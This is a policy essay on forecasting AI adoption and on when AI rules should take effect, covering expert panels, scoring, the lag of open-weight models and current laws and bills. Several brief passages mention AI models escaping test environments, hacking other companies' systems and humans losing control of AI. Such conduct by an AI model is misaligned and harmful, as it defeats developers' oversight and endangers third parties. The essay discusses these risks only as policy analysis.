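In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). To choose its 339 experts, FRI looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists and technical staff at leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel is therefore not a random sample of people who know about AI. FRI puts the same questions to members of the public and to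 superforecasters, who have an exceptional record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

For most numerical questions, each expert gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The expert thinks there is a 25% chance that the true figure will be below the 25th percentile, a 50% chance that it will be below the 50th, or median, and a 25% chance that it will be above the 75th.

One question was about the share of US work hours that generative AI assists. FRI will settle it with a later edition of the worker survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, or with a similar study that an expert panel selects. The median forecasts were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction market that reuses the question. The actual figure was 5.7% at the end of 2025, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost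 everyone underestimated it*, and 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026.

The panel's forecast for 2025 was therefore too low, but FRI had shown the experts a starting level of only 2%. That matches the midpoint of researchers' early estimate of 0.5 to 3.5%, which they called "highly speculative", according to CFO Dive. They later revised the range for November 2024 to 1.6 to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%.

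The experts expected AI's share of work hours to double in about a year, from 2% to 4%. It actually rose by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%. They underestimated the level and overestimated the growth. Averaging more experts' forecasts would not have helped, because all of them started from the same wrong number.

For later years, the assessment depends on whether the share keeps rising by a similar number of percentage points or at a similar percentage rate. Since late 2024, it has risen by about 1.5 percentage points a year, a relative increase of about 33% a year.

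| | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's median forecast | 8% | 18% |
| Same yearly rise in points | about 9% | about 13% |
| Same yearly percentage growth | about 10% | about 24% |

The panel's 2027 forecast looks slightly too low. Its 2030 forecast lies between the two projections, so the data don't yet show that the longer-term forecast is also too low.

### Economists' forecasts under three scenarios

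FRI also ran a study that separates forecasts of AI capabilities from forecasts of the economic effects those capabilities would have. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Each respondent gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030, then forecast economic outcomes both overall and under each scenario.

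The scenarios describe AI's capabilities, not its adoption, and a capability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The table gives one example from each scenario and the economists' answers.

| Scenario | Example of what AI can do in 2030 | Average probability | Work hours assisted, 2030 | Yearly GDP growth, 2025–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
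| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days | 47.4% | 12.9% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Outperform every freelance software engineer | 14.0% | 24.2% | 3.3% |
| Overall forecast | – | – | 10.1% | 2.5% |

Multiplying each scenario's forecast of work hours by its probability and adding the results gives 12.6%, not the overall forecast of 10.1%. The economists didn't necessarily contradict themselves, because these forecasts are medians, and only means have to average out to the overall forecast. Anyone who needs an expected value for a budget would do better to ask forecasters for means, or for full distributions from which to calculate them.

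The economists' forecasts of adoption already look low. If the share of hours keeps rising by 1.5 points a year, it will pass their 8.0% forecast for slow progress in mid-2027 and their overall forecast of 10.1% around the end of 2028. LEAP's experts forecast 18% for the same quantity, even though FRI had shown them a lower starting level than the 3.35% it showed the economists.

The choice of panel matters, and only 121 of the 4,866 economists and AI experts FRI contacted were in the final sample. The survey took eight hours on average, which may have put off busy people. Only two of the economists came from the group FRI had invited for being well known. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to economists from under-represented regions and experience levels, which made little difference to the results. This reweighting can't correct for any difference in outlook between people who accepted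 the invitation and people who ignored it.

### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

Two people can give different growth forecasts because they expect different AI, or because they expect the economy to respond differently to the same AI. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that most of the disagreement was about the AI itself. To test this, Karger and colleagues split the variance of economists' forecasts (a measure of their spread) into four parts. These are the results for GDP growth in 2030.

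| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economic response is more than fifty times as large as disagreement about capability. Both are small compared with each economist's own uncertainty, so most of the range would remain even if all the economists agreed.

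I think the 0.3% understates disagreement about capability. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so if one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, their different growth forecasts count as disagreement about the economy. Two economists may also imagine different AI when they read the same description. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider it minor, because respondents' written explanations showed broadly similar interpretations.

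The calculation also covers outcomes such as growth, employment and wealth, but not hours of AI use, which probably depend more on capability. Between the slow and rapid scenarios, the median forecast for hours of AI use at work triples, while forecast GDP growth rises by about two-thirds. Economists who explained why capable AI would add so little to growth most often cited slow and uneven diffusion.

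Employment forecasts also concern a late stage of diffusion. Anyone can submit a forecast on the site Metaculus, which publishes a median weighted toward recent forecasts. In December 2026, its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* showed forecasts of US employment 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3% over the next decade, so the gap by 2035 is roughly 7 percentage points. Metaculus treats the Bureau's projection as a rough guide to a future with little AI. It has also asked forecasters what they would expect if AI stopped improving, but has not yet published that comparison.

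These forecasts can't replace forecasts of adoption. Employment could rise in 2027 while AI spreads quickly, since firms may use AI for years before they cut jobs, or may never cut them. One participant notes that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though digital photography had made the work almost obsolete.

### Were most forecasters too slow?

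In October 2026 Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

| Outcome | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
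| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work hours assisted by AI | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

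Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most, so typical forecasters missed by even more. LEAP's later results show the same pattern. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected the longest METR time horizon, this time at an 80% success rate, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a new model before the survey closed.

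The scoring is informal, and Todd chose which forecasts to include. He had argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so he has some incentive to find that others were too cautious. He does report a forecast that may prove too high, a median of $225 billion for leading AI companies' revenue by the end of 2026. The misses in mathematics and programming are also closer to one surprise than to two, because faster progress in AI would raise scores in both.

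Errors in forecasting capability don't seem to carry over fully to forecasts of adoption. FrontierMath scores were almost three times the forecast, while hours of use were about 1.4 times the forecast, and starting from the wrong level can account for the miss on hours. Forecasts of little effect on GDP and jobs have held up so far. Errors in forecasting revenue need not carry over to adoption either, because a few customers account for much of the revenue. Bick and colleagues describe AI use at work as widespread but shallow. For more than 40% of job tasks, at least a fifth of the workers who do the task use AI for it, but that share reaches half for under 3% of tasks.

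A forecaster who predicted that AI capabilities would arrive later than they did should therefore raise the probability of a jump, but should not scale an adoption forecast by the same error.

### Combining the forecasts

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that half of US firms will use AI by mid-2029, according to the Census Bureau's survey. The forecaster first defines a capability jump by a named test and a deadline, then makes three estimates (all invented here). The probability of a jump is 0.4. If one happens, the probability that half of firms use AI by mid-2029 is 0.65, and if none happens it is 0.40. The combined probability is

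0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.26 + 0.24 = 0.50

Even certainty about a jump would raise the result only to 0.65.

Combining several people's ranges is harder. Suppose one expert expects AI to assist 10% of work hours in 2030, with an 80% range of 8–12%, and another expects 20%, with an 80% range of 18–22%. Averaging their percentiles gives a forecast of 15%, with a range of 13–17%. Giving each expert's distribution half the weight gives a range of about 9–21%, with little probability near 15%.

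For their main results, Karger and colleagues took the median of each percentile across respondents, citing evidence that this kind of method can be more accurate. They pooled whole distributions to show disagreement. Taking the median makes sense if the two experts are making noisy estimates of the same thing. But if one assumes a jump and the other doesn't, neither expects 15%. In that case, it is better to ask both for one forecast with a jump and one without, and to combine the answers as above.

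Adding more forecasters to a team doesn't always make its forecasts better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI forecasters with ten of Metaculus' professional forecasters. A team of the ten best AI forecasters scored only 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below. A forecaster who applies this result has to choose the best sources by their past scores, since any team looks good if someone picks it after the results are in. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting as an open challenge for AI systems, so their success on ordinary questions doesn't yet justify relying on them for the 0.65 and the 0.40.

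### Scoring with the Brier score

The Brier score measures the error of a probability forecast:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible forecast scores 1.

Forecasters get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 0.65. Reporting 0.65 gives an expected score of 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65², or about 0.23. Reporting 1 gives 0.65 × 0² + 0.35 × 1² = 0.35, and reporting 0.50 gives 0.25, both of which are worse.

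The combined forecast of 0.50 scores 0.25 whatever happens, the same score someone who knew nothing would get by always saying 50%. Scoring its parts is therefore more informative.

| What happens by mid-2029 | Forecast probability | Score for the jump forecast | Score for the adoption forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, half of firms use AI | 0.26 | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 | (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12 |
| Jump, fewer than half | 0.14 | 0.36 | (0.65 − 0)² = 0.42 |
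| No jump, half of firms use AI | 0.24 | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 | (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| No jump, fewer than half | 0.36 | 0.16 | (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16 |

Weighting the unrounded scores in the last column by their probabilities gives an expected score of 0.235. The combined forecast scores 0.25, so learning whether a jump has happened would reduce the expected error by only 6%. As with the economists' growth forecasts, most of the uncertainty lies within each scenario.

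Only one of the two conditional forecasts can be scored, because the jump either happens or doesn't. One result is also weak evidence of skill, since an event with a probability of 0.65 fails to happen about one time in three. To measure skill, the forecaster needs dozens of questions, preferably on different subjects and with near deadlines, and should compare the average score with that of a simple rule such as extending the logistic curve.

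### Updating after a new survey reading

Before a new reading arrives, the forecaster should write down how likely it would be if the forecast event happens and if it doesn't. Suppose the event is half of firms using AI by mid-2029, and the reading is whether the Census figure averages at least 30% over the six surveys up to the end of May 2027. The forecaster gives an average that high a probability of 0.6 if half of firms will be using AI by mid-2029, and 0.3 if they won't.

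If the average does reach 30%, Bayes' rule gives the new forecast in three steps:

1. The old probability of 0.50 is the same as odds of 0.50/0.50 = 1.
2. The result was 0.6/0.3 = 2 times as likely if half of firms will get there, so the new odds are 1 × 2 = 2.
3. Odds of 2 are a probability of 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67.

If the average falls short of 30%, the ratio is 0.4/0.7, and the probability drops to about 0.36.

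A high reading should raise the forecast less after a jump, because a jump makes a high reading more likely whether or not half of firms eventually adopt. Suppose a jump in early 2027 has already raised the forecast to 0.65, or odds of 1.86. Doubling these odds after a high reading would give a forecast of 0.79. But suppose the probability of a high reading is now 0.7 if half of firms eventually adopt and 0.45 if they don't. The odds should then be multiplied by only 1.56, which gives a forecast of about 0.74.

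### Common errors

The 0.79 in that example comes from counting one piece of evidence twice, which is easy to do with AI adoption. Better coding agents may already have helped the Census figures rise faster in 2026, so a forecaster who extends the recent pace and then raises the forecast because of the same agents may be counting their effect twice. Consecutive surveys are not independent evidence either. Someone who doubled the odds after each of six surveys would go from 50% to 98% in twelve weeks, possibly because of a single change in the trend. Agreement between expert panels is also weaker evidence than it seems when the experts have all read the same survey.

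Vague endpoints make forecasts hard to score, even in careful studies. FRI names a survey to settle its question about work hours and specifies what happens if that survey is no longer suitable. Its scenarios are harder to settle. For example, AI might outperform every freelance programmer by 2030 while robots still struggle in most homes, and FRI would then need a panel to judge which scenario fits best. A rule that took effect "in the rapid scenario" would therefore be open to legal dispute.

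The median is only part of a forecast. LEAP's median for 2030 is 18% of work hours, but its typical expert saw a one-in-four chance of less than 9%. Across LEAP questions for which experts gave ranges, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to individual experts' uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between them, and the median shows neither. Metaculus shows only medians on its main page, though it publishes the spread separately. If a policy would work well at 18% and badly at 9%, its designers need to know how likely 9% is, which they can't work out from the median.

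## Deciding when a rule should take effect

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma for any government that wants to steer a new technology. Steering is easy early on, when nobody knows what the technology's effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, people and firms have come to depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. His example is a British royal commission in the early days of motoring, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Strict rules on dust would have done nothing about exhaust fumes or traffic jams.

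A government can use an adoption forecast to estimate how long it can keep learning before a technology becomes hard to change, though the forecast can't remove this dilemma. The time available depends on the stage at which the harm arises.

### Matching the trigger to the harm

A trigger is the event or measured threshold that brings a rule into force. It has to come far enough before the harm to give people time to comply.

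| Where the harm arises | Example | Suitable trigger | Time from trigger to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the developer, before release | A model escapes from a test environment | Result of a capability test | Possibly none |
| Among a few malicious users, after release | A novice attacks a power grid with AI's help | First release of a model with that ability | Months, if the developer's safeguards hold |
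| Across society, with mass use | Thousands of employers reject good applicants because of faulty screening software | Measured adoption | Years |

For harm inside a developer, the rule has to be in force before the capability exists, because there may be no time to react afterwards. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs says that companies' models already "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A rule that applies only once a company releases a model comes too late to prevent harm during testing.

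Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or when it does more than half of AI research. Outsiders can test for the first, but only developers can see how much of their own research AI does. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, to track that share, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

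Some lawmakers prefer to use the computing power that goes into training a model, because a developer knows roughly what it will be in advance. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a US bill that its sponsor has since revised, would have covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. But a later model can have the same abilities and fall well below such a threshold. Estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation, allow a comparison:

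| Model | Release | Training operations | Score on Epoch AI's capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 half a year later with about one eighty-sixth of the computing. The threshold would cover Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI calls the estimate of Grok 4's computing speculative, but the threshold would still cover Grok 4 if the true figure were a quarter of the estimate.

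Measured adoption is a good trigger for rules on harms from mass use, because governments have time to watch adoption rise. But the law has to specify the survey and the wording of its question. A law set to take effect once 15% of American firms used AI would have done so in November 2025 only because the Census Bureau changed its question.

### How long defenders have to prepare

Malicious users need a model with the right abilities and no effective safeguards. They are most likely to get one from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers can monitor and ban users of a closed model, but they can't do this to people who run their own copies of published weights.

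AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have between when people can clearly see that AI will have a dangerous ability and when that ability is cheap and widely available. Her paper *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* starts from the observation that training the most advanced model gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper.

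A rule about the most advanced models can therefore concentrate on a few huge computing clusters, but a rule meant to keep a particular ability from everyone, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, has to cover more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Governments would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner concludes that governments can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it indefinitely, and should use the delay to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) earlier urged more attention to adaptation, as a complement to restricting what AI can do.

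The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough length for the buffer. In the newest estimate, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It has grown by one day each day since and will continue to until someone releases a better open-weight model. For defenders, the 64 days matter more than the current lag, because that is how long they had after the release of Fable 5.1 before an open-weight model with the same score came out.

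Defenders against cyberattacks seem to have longer. In October 2026, Barry compared models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

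| Ability | Lag of open-weight models | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General, best model (Raschka) | 93 days (64 at release) | December 2026 |
| General, best US model (Raschka) | 177 days (175 at release) | December 2026 |
| General, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Hacking (Barry) | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Hacking (AISI) | 4–7 months | July 2026 |

These estimates depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. AISI's simulated networks also have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company. A planner could reasonably allow for a lag of two to ten months, and about half a year for hacking.

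When the buffer ends, the ability is often cheaper as well as easier to get. A long attempt to break into one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 got about as far in a simulated corporate network, and an attempt of the same length cost an estimated $46. It takes longer before people can run such a model at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the most advanced AI within a year.

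In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that defenders would have a head start in finding and fixing flaws in important software. MLex reported in June that more financial firms were getting access to Mythos, and that Andrew Strait, an AISI official, had warned that open models might be only five to seven months behind.

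By that estimate, the buffer ended between September and November 2026, five to seven months after April. It may have lasted longer for Mythos than for other models. AISI cautioned that its measured lag can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jump in hacking ability, which was among the largest AISI had seen.

In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and power grids often lack the capacity to defend themselves. Finding a flaw early also helps only if users install the fix in time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had built working attacks from Firefox browser fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000, so publishing a fix can now help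 attackers exploit the flaw it repairs.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Governments and companies can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, or they can predict it sooner, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps novices with biology. American restrictions on open-weight models would add little delay at present, because the best open-weight model is Chinese and, by Raschka's measure, about three months ahead of the best American one. Earlier prediction restricts nobody and works even when the next model comes from another country.

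### Timetables in current laws and bills

The EU's AI Act sets duties, such as risk management and human oversight, for high-risk uses of AI like screening job applicants. They were to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

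When the European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, it explained the delay by saying that technical standards were late and that many member states had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without the delay, firms would have had to comply with duties whose details were unfinished. These reasons had little to do with how many firms were using AI.

The Commission originally wanted the duties to start some months after it had confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than the two new dates. Legislators fixed the dates instead. Fixed dates are easier for firms to plan around, but the duties will apply even if the standards aren't ready. A forecaster should also allow for another postponement, since one has already happened.

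The Act shows how long policy lead time can be. This is the time from the decision to make a rule until the rule applies, including drafting and negotiation. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, so its high-risk duties will have taken at least six years and eight months to apply. The share of EU firms using AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2025. ChatGPT came out while legislators were negotiating, and the final Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models that the proposal lacked.

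The United States has no comparable federal law yet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models. One of them, the revised FRONTIER Act, has no binding federal safety standards, and the other two are stricter.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would check the models. Because the requirement applies at release, it is suited to preventing misuse by outsiders but would do less about models that companies use only internally.

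The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, would cover AI companies' internal use of their models. Government evaluators inside the companies would test a model before the company used or released it. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt dangerous models would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem.

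A quick emergency power is a sensible complement to slower rules. But the Secretary needs good information to use it, and most of the measures that would provide that information would start 18 months later. Until then, the government would depend on the testing CAISI already does and on what companies choose to reveal.

| Rule | What makes the duties apply | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
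| EU high-risk duties | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | In law, postponed once |
| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | Newly introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | A developer wants to use or release an advanced model; most measures start after 18 months | Discussion draft |

### A law enacted in July 2027

Suppose Congress enacts a law in July 2027 and most of it applies 18 months later, in January 2029. If we date the decision to legislate to November 2026, when the SAFE AI Act's sponsors published their outline, the policy lead time is 26 months. The next table compares January 2029 with the projected dates when half of American firms will be using AI, and with the spread of a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model in July 2027.

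| Event | Expected date | A law that applies in January 2029 is |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models gain the dangerous ability | September 2027 to May 2028 | 8 to 16 months late |
| Half of firms use AI, at the recent faster pace | June 2028 | 7 months late |
| Half of firms use AI, at the past year's average pace | Late December 2028 | on time |
| Half of firms use AI, if the ceiling is 60% | Late December 2029 | a year early |

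One starting date can't suit all of these. A law timed for mass use would take effect far too late to deal with the malicious users, so the duties that concern them need an earlier date or an emergency power.

The technology would also change during the wait. If AI's time horizon doubles every 131 days, as METR estimates, it would increase about 18-fold in 18 months. If a law specified particular test tasks in July 2027, every new model might pass them by January 2029. It would be safer for the law to name the danger and let an agency update the tests.

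Nobody knows when harm will begin, even harm from mass use, so a government has to decide whether to risk starting a rule too early or too late. If the rule starts too early, firms pay to comply before there is much harm to prevent, and the rule may target the wrong thing. If it starts too late, people suffer harm that it could have prevented.

Suppose each month of being early has one fixed cost and each month of being late has another. Moving the start date back by a month saves money if the harm has not begun, and costs money if it has. These effects balance at the date when

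probability that the harm has begun = cost of a month early / (cost of a month early + cost of a month late)

If starting a month late is twice as bad as starting a month early, the right-hand side is 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, so the rule should take effect when the chance that the harm has begun reaches 33%.

To turn this into dates, suppose that serious harm begins when half of firms use AI. The earlier projections gave dates for three speeds of adoption, and the example forecaster put 60% on a ceiling near 100%, 25% on one near 60% and 15% on one below half. If the three speeds are equally likely, there is a 20% chance that half of firms will use AI by June 2028, 40% by December 2028, 68% by August 2029 and 85% by January 2031. (The chance for the end of 2029 is 77%, slightly above the 70% in the earlier forecast.)

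| A month late costs | Probability needed | Rule should start | Enact it by, with an 18-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times as much as a month early | 10% | June 2028 | December 2026 |
| Twice as much | 33% | December 2028 | June 2027 |
| The same | 50% | August 2029 | February 2028 |
| A quarter as much | 80% | January 2031 | July 2029 |

The hypothetical law of July 2027 therefore suits a government that thinks being late is about twice as bad as being early. If a government thought being late was only a ninth as bad as being early, it would need a 90% probability that half of firms were using AI by the date it chose. In this example, the probability that half of firms will ever use AI is only 85%, so that government shouldn't set a date at all.

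The harms are the hardest part to estimate, and they rarely stay constant. A faulty hiring system does more damage each month as more employers rely on it. The harm from a catastrophe can't be expressed as a monthly figure. The calculation is still useful because two people who accept the same forecast can see whether they disagree about the harms.

### Waiting for evidence or acting before harm

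In a careful essay from May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against acting too early. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts something because of harm that people expect but have not seen, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. By this test, the MONITOR Act's approval system would have the first two features but not the third, since Congress would have passed it.

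The essay's central argument against restrictions is based on the lag between closed and open-weight models. If keeping dangerous models from the public gains only a few months, governments should spend their effort on making society more resilient. Restrictions meant to gain more time would have to keep expanding, from closed models to open-weight ones and perhaps to the movement of researchers.

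Narayanan and Kapoor also give examples of early restrictions that look misguided today. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online, even to readers with no criminal intent. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

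Another argument for waiting, similar to Collingridge's dust example, is that laws against the catastrophic risks of future AI would aim at the wrong targets. The law professor Paul Ohm attributes this view to Narayanan and Kapoor in his Jotwell review of their work. People at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but they couldn't have predicted electricity. Ohm notes that the argument applies only to aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, not to laws about harms that AI already causes. Newsom said in his veto message that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

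Supporters of early action think the greater danger is that government will move too slowly. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, points to social media, where Congress let companies regulate themselves, which Schiff considers a failure. *Radical Optionality* accepts that nobody knows what advanced AI will be able to do or how best to govern it, but argues that the government should start building its capacity to respond now, because some oversight will be inevitable.

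Policy lead time strengthens the case for acting early, because if a government waits until harm is visible, the harm will continue until a rule takes effect. With the 26-month lead time in the example, a harm that became obvious in January 2028 would have no rule against it until March 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar case from the early internet. They write that attackers had the upper hand for a while after malicious programs began to spread, and that government action on cybersecurity could plausibly have reduced the damage.

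The two sides partly agree. Narayanan and Kapoor regard voluntary testing before release as a mild measure that could give defenders time. Toner also opposes indefinite restrictions but supports short delays. However, she warns that preparation may not be enough if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years.

The case for waiting is strongest for harms from mass use, because they build up over years, their form is hard to predict, and governments can measure adoption along the way. For misuse, open-weight models catch up within a few months, which is a good reason not to rely on restrictions alone. It is also a reason to start preparing before the dangerous model comes out, since a few months is too short to pass a law.

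The open-weight lag is little use for predicting harms inside a developer, because a company's most advanced model can escape from a test whether or not anyone else has a copy. Toner says the argument for adaptation buffers does not cover the risk of people losing control of AI, because society has no experience of adapting to that. Waiting for visible harm is hardest to defend for risks like these, and a duty to test and report during development is a light burden if the danger turns out to be small.

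### Thresholds and review dates

A legislature can avoid choosing a date by passing a rule now that applies only when a measured threshold is reached. Legislators then negotiate the rule before the danger is urgent, and the only delay left is between reaching the threshold and the rule taking effect. The threshold has to be low enough to allow for that delay.

For a rule that should apply when half of firms use AI, the logistic curve gives the right threshold. If the ceiling is 100% and the delay after the trigger is *d* years, the rule should be triggered when the share of firms using AI reaches

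1 / (1 + e^(*k* × *d*))

where *k* is the speed of adoption.

| Delay after the trigger | Threshold at the past year's average speed (0.504) | Threshold at the recent speed (0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 32% of firms | 27% of firms |
| 6 months | 44% of firms | 42% of firms |

The latest Census reading is 25.0%, so if adoption continues at the recent speed, the government would need to trigger a rule with an 18-month delay almost immediately. With a six-month delay, it could wait for adoption to rise another 17 points before triggering the rule. Most of the work needed to shorten the delay, such as writing standards and hiring inspectors, can begin before anyone knows when adoption will reach the threshold. The EU postponed its duties because this work was late.

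For misuse, the trigger should be the first closed model that passes a test of the dangerous ability. Every later step has to fit within a buffer of roughly two to ten months, which rules out an 18-month delay. A government could instead prepare instructions for hospitals, banks and power companies in advance and send them the day a model passes.

Capability thresholds also give developers a reason to score just below them, so someone else should run the tests. Among the US bills, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent organisations, while the SAFE AI Act uses government evaluators. Independent organisations may find it easier to hire experts, but they could lose business by being strict if developers choose and pay them.

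Foreign models and models the rules don't cover can also pass a threshold. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* said that the White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly did not cover open-weight ones. A government that tests only cooperating companies' closed models would know when a buffer begins but could miss when it ends.

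Review dates help with changes that nobody thought to measure, but the reviews have to be frequent enough to keep up with the technology. At METR's estimated pace, AI's time horizon would grow about sevenfold between annual reviews. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI with transformative abilities arrives in the late 2020s. A legislature can't rewrite a law every few months, but an agency can publish new test results that often, and the law can require legislators to reconsider the rule when the results cross a stated threshold.

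Legislators should also consider what happens if they miss the review. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft from the FRONTIER Act's sponsor that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. If Congress did nothing, the states would regain their powers when the three years ended, whereas a safety rule with an end date would lapse and its protection would be lost. An automatic end date therefore makes sense for a rule that may regulate the wrong thing, but a rule against irreversible harm should stay in force until legislators vote to change it.

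## Choosing policies for the period before widespread use

How fast AI spreads affects what a government should do, as well as when its rules should start. People who suddenly lose their jobs in large numbers need money within weeks. If the same losses come over a decade, workers have time to retrain and new firms have time to hire them.

### What the speed of adoption does to paid work

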